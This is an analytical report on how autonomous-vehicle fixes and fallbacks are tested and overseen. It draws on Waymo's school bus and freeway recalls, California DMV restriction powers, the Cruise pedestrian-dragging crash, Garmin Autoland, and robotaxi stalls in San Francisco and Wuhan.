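Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service in school districts. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. Early that month, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year.

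One of these happened on the morning of 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms without hitting anyone.

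On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's remedy for school bus violations was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

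The missing total matters because the periods before and after the remedy were different lengths. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks. If NHTSA had counted 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks, most would have come after the remedy, but the weekly rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1. NHTSA's statement is therefore good evidence that violations continued, but it doesn't show whether the remedy reduced them.

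### What would have exposed the weakness?

The January incident suggests that Waymo needed to test more than the driving software. The car stopped, as the remedy was meant to ensure, but then a person gave it the wrong answer. The software could have passed a test that checked only whether it still tried to get out of the bus's way. The test should have counted every time a car passed a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the cause.

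Waymo could have tested its remote assistants by sending them recorded scenes during their ordinary shifts and counting the wrong answers. Even a low error rate can cause regular violations. Suppose the cars meet 4,000 stopped buses a week and ask for help with 400 of them. If the assistants get one answer in 200 wrong, they would cause about two violations a week, even if the driving software were perfect.

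The parking lot test was too small to find a rare fault. Suppose the two cars met a stopped bus 100 times in those four hours and made no mistakes. Cars that make a mistake once in 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of the same result. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that the fleet handled thousands of school bus encounters every week (Education Week, 2026). Even if only some of those buses had stopped for children, a few weeks of shadow running could have supplied enough cases to test the software, though not the assistants.

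Judging the correction by citations would have taken longer. The 12 citations linked to the fault came over 51 days, or about one every four days. With the correction in every car, nearly two weeks without a citation would have been good evidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 18 weeks without one would have been needed to show that it had fallen by nine-tenths. The 12-day staged release was too short for either, because many of the cars were still running the old software.

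The bus cameras were a faster and more independent check, since they record violations whether or not the police issue a ticket. Waymo could have compared the district's footage with its own driving logs each evening, and used the software version in each car to tell whether a violation came from the old release or the corrected one.

Peña also told KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, but gave no rate for either group. The claim may be true, since five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's 24 in about half a school year would be less than 1% of the total. But Waymo's cars could have been worse than the average driver if they also made up less than 1% of the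 traffic that met stopped buses.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, NHTSA asked for most of what an outside judge would need. It wanted to know how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which software version was running in each incident, and what role remote assistance played. It also asked for every relevant test and simulation, with the criteria Waymo had used to judge the results. But the correction had reached the whole fleet more than two weeks earlier.

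### Who should judge the evidence?

Banks have long experience with this problem because they use models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks that the people who validate a model should generally not be the ones who build or use it, and that they should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some of the testing if someone independent reviews it critically.

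The 2011 guidance calls this "effective challenge" and says it depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch has the wrong incentive, and one whose objections the bank can ignore has no influence. The guidance doesn't mention AI, but it defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, which clearly covers a neural network that scores loan applicants. The definition fits an AI agent that negotiates with customers by email much less well, because the agent's output is a series of actions and there may be no later figure to compare it with.

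In the school bus case, nobody outside Waymo had everything that effective challenge requires. The district had a strong incentive to find violations and cameras to record them, but it couldn't inspect the software or make Waymo stop. NHTSA could demand documents and impose fines for withholding them, but it was reviewing a remedy that Waymo had already deployed. Inside Waymo, one committee approved the correction and a separate Safety Board later decided on the recall. It's unclear from the recall report whether either group was independent of the engineers who wrote the software.

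Banking's rule would not fully solve this problem, because a bank's validators usually work for the bank. They can be independent of the developers and still share the bank's interest in keeping a profitable model running. Eide and Holt go further by calling for an accredited outside body to assess a robot's abilities. But they leave the final permission to the organisation that runs the site and a named person responsible for the robot. If that organisation is a care home that has already paid for the robot, it may want the robot to pass.

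Waymo began installing its correction six days after deciding to release it, and waiting for an outside review would have left the faulty version on the road longer. Declaring that a fix has worked doesn't require the same speed. Someone outside the company should decide whether the evidence is good enough, using a pass mark set before the results come in. Waymo's freeway remedy raises the same concern. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June 2026, nine days after it started installing an update, according to its report to NHTSA. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it then issued another recall over closed freeway lanes in November.

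An outside judge also needs less expertise for this second decision. Reviewing a driving model takes specialists, but a city official can count how many times a car passed a stopped school bus. In Austin, the test might have required 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses without a violation, checked against the school district's cameras. Trained drivers could have sat behind the wheel during school travel hours until the cars met that standard. This would have cost Waymo money for a few weeks, and the company had little reason to volunteer while it believed the problem was already fixed.

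## Who can restrict a system that is already in service?

A supervised test takes weeks, and several parties can restrict the cars in the meantime. In California, the company can withdraw its cars from a road at any time, the DMV can order them off, and emergency officials can temporarily clear them from an area. The federal regulator, NHTSA, works mainly through recalls, which don't by themselves stop a car from driving. All of these powers except the emergency one were used during Waymo's first year of freeway service.

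### A service narrower than its permit

The DMV had approved freeways as part of Waymo's ODD by March 2025, but the company didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced the rides for a growing number of riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, the company may change the operating limits of some or all of its cars at various times, for example by keeping them away from certain road features or out of certain weather. Waymo can tighten or loosen these limits without asking permission, as long as they stay within the limits the DMV approved.

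Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported at the launch of the freeway service that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, expected collisions to be more severe at freeway speeds. Construction and police activity can also be different on freeways, and both caused the trouble that followed.

### The company restricts itself

Two bodies inside Waymo made the decisions in spring 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and the agency published. The Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive, and the Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall.

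On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more such incidents followed on 19 April. The committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes. The cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The April restriction had either ended by then or never covered the Bay Area. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and fixed the root causes. CBS News reports that this pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

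The committee could act within a day because Waymo owns the cars and controls their software, so it needed no legal power or outside approval. The Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June, 20 days after the committee's restriction.

This division of work is sensible because an unnecessary restriction costs the company some fares and can end the next day, while a recall is a formal finding that the vehicles have a safety defect. But both bodies are part of a company that loses business while its cars stay off the freeways.

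### What the June recall did

Federal rules give a manufacturer five working days to report a safety defect after deciding that one exists. Waymo's report is dated 12 June and covers 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) replied with a letter that acknowledged the recall, gave it a number and asked Waymo to check the details.

The agency didn't order any car off the road. Waymo (2024) had described an earlier recall as a way to inform the public of a software update, and said the update had not interrupted service. In June 2026 the cars were off the freeways because of the committee's decision in May, but they still drove on city streets.

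Under California's rules, the DMV can immediately suspend vehicles if NHTSA has an open recall of their driving system. It could have used this power in June against recalled cars in the state, even on roads where the fault didn't matter. This gives companies a reason to delay deciding that a fault is a defect. The DMV can reduce this risk by using the power sparingly when a company reports early and has already withdrawn its cars from the dangerous roads.

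### The return to freeways

Waymo installed new software from 16 to 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed cars that might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and allow more help from remote assistants.

Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June but did not reopen them to the public until 29 July. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that the company had used simulation and other tests during the pause and planned to restore the service gradually. The service returned first in Phoenix. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that the Bay Area and Los Angeles were to follow within days.

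Waymo made this decision based on its own evidence. Its DMV-approved ODD still included freeways, so it didn't need an amended permit to return to them. By September it had also extended freeway service to Austin.

### The autumn incidents

The next recall report, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None of the 11 caused a collision or injury.

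Eleven incidents without a collision provide only limited reassurance. Even if each had a one-in-five chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 9% chance (0.8¹¹) that all 11 would end safely. A car that hits a road worker at freeway speed will probably kill them.

It is also hard to tell how much the June remedy helped. Waymo's reports list 13 incidents in the first six months of freeway service and 11 in the three and a half months after public rides resumed. But the service had grown in between, and California's required mileage reports give each car's total without separating out freeway miles. The DMV would have to ask Waymo for its freeway mileage to find out whether the rate of incidents per freeway mile had fallen.

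Waymo narrowed its own operational design domain (ODD) on 6 November, the same day one of its cars tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The patrol cars were slowing traffic so that a crew could clear debris, and several officers had to block the Waymo car with their cruisers. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that a video of the incident drew more than 3.3 million views.

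The date of another incident affects how well that restriction seems to have worked. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the same date and places the incident on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Yet the recall report, as Rivers describes it, lists three incidents on 9 November.

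Both dates could be right if there were two groups of three cars. In that case, the second group entered closed lanes three days after Waymo narrowed its limits, so the restriction either covered too little or didn't work. If all three incidents happened on 5 November, Waymo responded before the DMV stepped in. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents came "despite a prior restriction". This fits the later date better, but the department didn't say which restriction it meant.

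### The DMV steps in

The DMV's freeway ban of 11 November covers driverless testing as well as paid rides. The department imposed it because it found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order has no end date. Before the department lifts it, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo's cars can still use freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

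The department could ask Waymo about the problem without waiting for the company to report it. Its rules let it demand details of an incident after a credible report from another agency, from the public or on a publicly accessible platform, which would include a widely shared video. It can set a shorter deadline if it believes there may be an imminent hazard. A company that doesn't answer risks losing its permit.

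The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, according to The Straits Times. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy, and Rivers reports that the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Given the five-day rule, Waymo probably decided on this recall no earlier than 12 November, the day after the DMV's order. The other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's signal before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for this recall on 6 November. Rivers reports that each recall appears to cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

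### California's graded powers

Section 228.22 of the DMV's rules, adopted in April 2026, lets the department restrict part of a service when the problem doesn't require suspending the whole permit. It can:

- reduce the number of cars in an area
- shrink the ODD, for example by removing a type of road or kind of weather
- shorten the hours of operation
- require a test driver or support worker in the car

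These are examples, so the department can devise other restrictions. The freeway order combines two of the examples, since it withdraws permission to drive on freeways but only for cars with nobody at the wheel.

| Power | Who uses it | Typical reason | Warning | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company restriction | Manufacturer | Its own judgement | None | Manufacturer |
| Ordinary restriction or suspension | DMV | Unreasonable risk or misleading information | 30 days | DMV |
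| Immediate restriction or suspension | DMV | Imminent hazard or open federal recall | None | DMV |
| Emergency area | Emergency official | Fire, crash or other emergency | Two minutes to direct the fleet | Official, who sets the duration |

The clause on immediate restrictions in section 228.22 is part of the rules for deployment, but it applies when a company's "testing" poses an imminent hazard, so a manufacturer might argue that it doesn't cover a commercial service. This probably makes little difference, because section 228.24 gives the DMV the same power when deployment poses an imminent hazard.

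To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer submits data describing how it has fixed the deficiencies. If the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The rules set no threshold for this evidence and no deadline for the DMV's answer.

### Hearings after the fact

Section 228.26 gives the manufacturer a right to a hearing. When the DMV gives 30 days' notice, the manufacturer can ask within ten days for a hearing before the order takes effect. If the DMV hasn't decided the case by the order's effective date, it must postpone the order.

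An immediate restriction stays in force while the manufacturer challenges it. The manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. If Waymo received the order on 11 November, it had until 16 November to request a hearing, and the department had to hold it by 7 December at the latest. In that case, the deadline for the request had passed before the public learned of the order.

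Holding the hearing after the order is reasonable when people may be in danger, but this hearing offers limited protection. The DMV's director runs it or appoints a department officer or employee to run it, and it covers only whether there were grounds for the order. A company that accepts that the order was justified, but believes it has since fixed the fault, has to persuade the same officials who imposed the restriction.

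### Two minutes to clear an area

Since 1 July 2026, the DMV has required companies with driverless cars or other light driverless vehicles to accept electronic "geofencing" messages from emergency officials. Each message marks an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars stay in or enter the area may face a restriction or suspension.

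The two minutes cover only the company's instruction to its fleet, and the cars then need more time to respond. At 25 mph a car travels about 0.8 miles in two minutes, which is acceptable if officials are closing several blocks around a fire. At 65 mph it travels more than two miles. The Highway Patrol could hardly have used a geofence to stop the car on Interstate 280, because the danger was moving along the freeway with the traffic.

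Another rule would have been more useful there. It requires companies to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, and their remote staff must be able to immobilise the car or move it as an official directs. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. An officer driving at freeway speed may not have had time to call.

Officials also have to set up the geofencing system in advance. Once an official gives notice that they want to use it, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A city that gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August, too late for the Fourth of July, when Waymo cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's celebrations. SFist reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie later asked state regulators for new rules on driverless taxis at large events.

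### Why is it harder to restore an envelope than to narrow it?

A simple calculation explains why it should be harder to return to a road than to leave it. Let p be the probability that a dangerous fault is present, H the expected harm per week if it is, and C the weekly cost of keeping the cars off the road. The restriction is worthwhile as long as

p × H > C, or p > C / H.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault would cause $10 million of harm a week and restricting the cars would cost $1 million a week. The company should then withdraw its cars on a suspicion, as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds 10%, but it needs strong evidence to return them, because it must be more than 90% sure that the fix has worked.

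A company that expects to pay only half of the harm would compare the same $1 million with $5 million, and would return the cars to service once it was 80% sure. Someone outside the company should therefore decide when the cars return, even if the company has been honest about the evidence.

Under California's rules, someone outside the company judges the remedy only if the DMV imposed the restriction, as it did in November but not in May. Who judges the remedy therefore depends on who acts first, even if the cars and the type of fault are almost the same. A company that quickly restricts its own cars may avoid a DMV order and keep that decision for itself.

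That incentive is useful up to a point, because it encourages companies to withdraw dangerous cars at once. The DMV could keep it by letting a company narrow its limits without permission, but require notice and evidence perhaps two weeks before the company returns to a road it left for safety reasons. That would give the department time to object. Routine changes, such as avoiding a street during a parade, would be exempt.

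Waymo can gather some of the evidence on the freeways with trained drivers in the cars, but ordinary driving would produce it slowly. The whole fleet had 11 known incidents in about six weeks, so supervised cars driving a twentieth as many freeway miles would encounter a similar problem about once every 11 weeks. Waymo should therefore deliberately send them to construction zones with different arrangements of cones, both by day and at night.

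The DMV could also restore the service in stages. It might first allow driverless cars on a few freeways by day, then at night, and then across the network. The order could state in advance what evidence each stage requires, so that Waymo would know what it had to prove and the public could check whether it had.

### Acting too late

The DMV's order came seven months after the first Phoenix incident and almost six months after the seven Bay Area cars entered closed lanes. The DMV's partial restrictions were new in the spring, and Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May, so there was a good case for waiting then, but a much weaker one by mid-October.

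Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Seven cars in one day are hard to dismiss that way, but when eight incidents are spread over five weeks, each can look like an exception. A trigger fixed in advance would help. For example, a permit could require a company to pause freeway service after three entries into closed lanes within 30 days. If the eight incidents were evenly spaced, the pause would have begun around 11 October, a month before the DMV's order.

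The permit could set the limit per million freeway miles to avoid unnecessary pauses as the fleet grows. This would require freeway mileage, which the DMV's routine reports leave out.

### Restricting too much

A restriction can also cause harm. A recent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety report found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, but cautioned that differences in reporting make the comparison difficult. If the figure is roughly right, passengers who switch to human drivers face about four times the crash rate. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeway access could also change the routes, length and cost of rides.

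The best argument for graded powers is that they let officials restrict one part of a service while leaving the rest in operation. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets, and those on ordinary streets could continue. A full suspension in California would have stopped many trips that had nothing to do with freeway construction. Officials who could only suspend a whole permit might also have hesitated longer before acting.

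The DMV could have imposed an even narrower restriction, such as a ban on driverless freeway trips at night or near scheduled roadworks. That would have let Waymo keep more of its service, but it would have worked only if the cars avoided every closure, and the police traffic break on Interstate 280 wasn't on any schedule. A ban on all driverless freeway trips was reasonable while the cause was unknown. The ban will be harder to justify if Waymo can show that its cars fail only in one kind of construction zone.

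Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said California's new DMV rules gave companies "a clear, workable path to test and deploy", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

### Powers that stop at the state line

The DMV's order applies only in California, but Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin using the same driving technology. Potter reports that the nationwide pause came days after the DMV's finding. If California's officials were right about the hazard, people in the other states faced it too, and their protection depended on Waymo's voluntary decision to pause.

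NHTSA covers the whole country, but in this case its main role was to receive and publish Waymo's recall reports. Representative Kevin Mullin, who represents part of the Bay Area, has proposed a bill with national standards that would require driverless car companies to communicate better with emergency workers and local officials. SFist's account of the bill doesn't mention a power to take cars off a type of road.

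State control lets California act without waiting for a national agreement, and road conditions differ enough that a restriction in one state may be unnecessary in another. But a software fault that makes cars drive between cones probably calls for a restriction in other states too. The California order wouldn't stop Waymo from bringing freeway rides back to Phoenix first, as it did in July. California could reduce this problem by publishing each immediate restriction on the day it takes effect and sending the evidence to NHTSA and every state where the company operates.

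## Is the fallback mode itself safe?

An official order to leave a road takes hours or days, but when something goes wrong in traffic, the car has to restrict its own operation within seconds by switching to its fallback mode. Stopping at the kerb is usually safe for one car on an ordinary street. But in 2023 a driverless car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street during its fallback manoeuvre, and since then large groups of stopped robotaxis have blocked roads in San Francisco and Wuhan. A fallback mode therefore needs its own evidence of safety, both for a single car and for a whole fleet.

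### Handing over in time

Many fallbacks use runtime assurance, which means checking a system's safety while it runs. Lui Sha and other engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed an influential version, the Simplex design, in the 1990s. In this design, a complex controller does the job, and may include learned software that nobody can fully verify. When danger is near, a monitor passes control to a simpler controller that performs less well but that engineers can show is safe. The base-stock rule in the supply chain that Dai and colleagues describe is a simple controller of this kind.

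Under this design, nobody has to prove that the complex controller is safe, as long as the monitor always switches while the simple one can still recover. Let R be the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can reach safety without causing harm on the way. If the monitor checks every δ seconds, the rule is

switch at time t if the system could be outside R by time t + δ.

The monitor has to look ahead because handing over no longer helps once the system has left R.

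Braking is the easiest example. A car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The simple controller needs τ seconds to apply the brakes, and then slows the car at a steady rate a. The monitor should switch when

d ≤ v(δ + τ) + v²/(2a).

Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car slows at 5 metres per second squared. It covers up to 12 metres before the brakes act and 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch at 52 metres.

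### The fallback has limits too

On a wet road, the same car might slow at only 2.5 metres per second squared and need 92 metres to stop. If the engineers had tested only on dry roads and set the switch at 52 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at more than 30 mph, even though the monitor and the brakes both worked as designed.

The fallback therefore has its own operating envelope, which must include every condition in which the main system may act and any others the car might stray into. Its list of permitted actions can be short, perhaps only braking and steering to the kerb. But the fallback has to carry them out on ice, with a broken sensor or without a data connection, because those are the reasons for the handover.

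Driverless cars also lack a fallback that is both simple and good. Braking in a straight line is simple but leaves the car in a traffic lane. Pulling over clears the lane but requires cameras, a map and predictions about other road users, so it depends on much of the same complex software as normal driving. If the car switched to the fallback because that software made a mistake, the fallback may repeat the mistake.

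The industry calls the stopped state a "minimal risk condition", which makes it sound safer than it is. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, so a car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road could qualify.

### A pull-over with a pedestrian under the car

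On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from reports by a law firm and an engineering firm that Cruise had hired to investigate.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
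|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | A spinning wheel triggers a slowdown |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

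The car's fallback was to pull over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it still, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle, since a car left in a lane can cause a second crash. In this case, the software wrongly registered a side collision when a person was under the car.

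The mistake came from the same perception system that had failed before the crash. The software had stopped tracking the pedestrian reliably after the other driver hit her, and just before impact she was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. The fallback then used this poor information to decide whether to stop or move.

A much cruder signal, which didn't depend on recognising a pedestrian, limited the harm. Her body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel began to spin, and the software slowed the car because it could no longer control the car's motion properly. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

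Ordinary road testing would almost certainly have missed this fault. Cruise estimated from driving records and simulations that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California's minimum of 50,000 test miles would have had at most a 0.5% chance of producing one. Yet a fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would have one every 5 to 50 weeks. To test such a fallback, engineers have to stage the emergency, for example by placing dummies under and beside a car on a closed track.

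NHTSA's investigation record lists 950 vehicles affected by the recall. Cruise reported to the agency that with the new software the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The remedy has to pass that test, but the test covers only one arrangement of car and pedestrian. The report doesn't describe how the software would respond if, for example, a real side impact trapped a cyclist.

Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved. The timeline supports this, because the remote staff saw the pedestrian on the bonnet in the video and connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second. The engineering firm also accepted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

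California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Landing an aircraft automatically

Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so if the pilot can no longer fly, the fallback has to land the plane. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length. It announces the emergency by radio, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically.

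Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had put on oxygen masks and could have flown the aircraft themselves, but chose to leave the system in control.

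One success is weak statistical evidence, since a system that works only one time in twenty could still succeed on its first attempt. The tests required for certification are better evidence. Engineers could test Autoland as a separate product with a defined job and known runways. The Cruise car had to select a stopping place on a street it had just misinterpreted, and nobody on board could overrule it.

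The aircraft using Autoland also had the advantage of being the only one in trouble, since air traffic controllers can clear a runway for one emergency landing. If a shared fault made a hundred aircraft near Denver start landing themselves, they would all need the same few runways at once, even if every Autoland system worked perfectly.

### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis had a similar problem the same day, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes asked a remote assistant for confirmation before going, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early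 days.

Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops include some made for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion.

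These figures suggest that most of the cars could handle most of the intersections. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A cautious check that worked for one car at a time became a bottleneck when hundreds of cars needed it at once.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 incidents blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance's arrival by 40 minutes. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but the city recorded at least four such incidents and believes its count is too low.

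Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension didn't remove cars from the street, and those heading for a depot still had to cross dark intersections. Sending every car home in an emergency also requires working depots, and some of Waymo's own facilities had lost power.

### Why the answers slowed down

Remote help can quickly become overloaded. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car normally sends one request every 40 minutes, the staff receive 20 a minute and answer them promptly.

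Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a request after every 10 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the staff would receive 80 requests a minute, twice what they can handle. The queue therefore grows until so many cars are waiting that new requests fall to 40 a minute. Each of the 800 cars then gets an answer every 800/40 = 20 minutes on average. It drives for 10 of those minutes and waits for the other 10, so half the fleet is standing still at any moment.

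The company could almost remove the queue by doubling the number of remote assistants or halving the cars' requests for help. It can't hire and train assistants during a power cut, so it has to keep extra assistants in reserve or reduce the requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argues in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for major failures.

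Extra staff might still struggle if they treated each car separately. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut. An assistant who told a car at the back of the line to proceed could not help until someone had moved the car in front.

The telephone line for emergency services failed too. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The calls came about once every ten minutes on average, so two people with no other duties could probably have answered them. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed answers on this line as well.

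Waymo had some warning of this weakness. During an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Changes after the power cut

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so its staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. At a hearing covered by ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), product director Chinmay Jain said cars in such a region would no longer need to contact remote assistants at dark traffic lights.

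This puts fewer requests in the queue, but it also removes a human check. If all 7,000 crossings on 20 December were free of crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be about one per 2,300 crossings. At that upper bound, another outage of the same size would produce about three crashes. The bound for crossings without human help is weaker, because assistants had confirmed some of the 7,000. Waymo could get better evidence from simulation and from trained drivers supervising the cars at dark signals.

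An earthquake would be a harder test. It might cut the mobile phone network along with the electricity, so Waymo might be unable to tell its cars about the blackout. It could also start fires and close evacuation routes. In the Cyprus Mail article, Koopman says regulators should require some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size and test them with city agencies, including on the road if an agency asks.

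The July 2026 stalls had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) attributes them to holiday gridlock, and *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic. Better handling of dark signals doesn't help a car stuck in gridlock. The fallback also gets worse as the battery drains, since a car that could have moved aside at 9 p.m. may need a tow truck by midnight.

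### A whole fleet stops in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles colliding with some of the cars.

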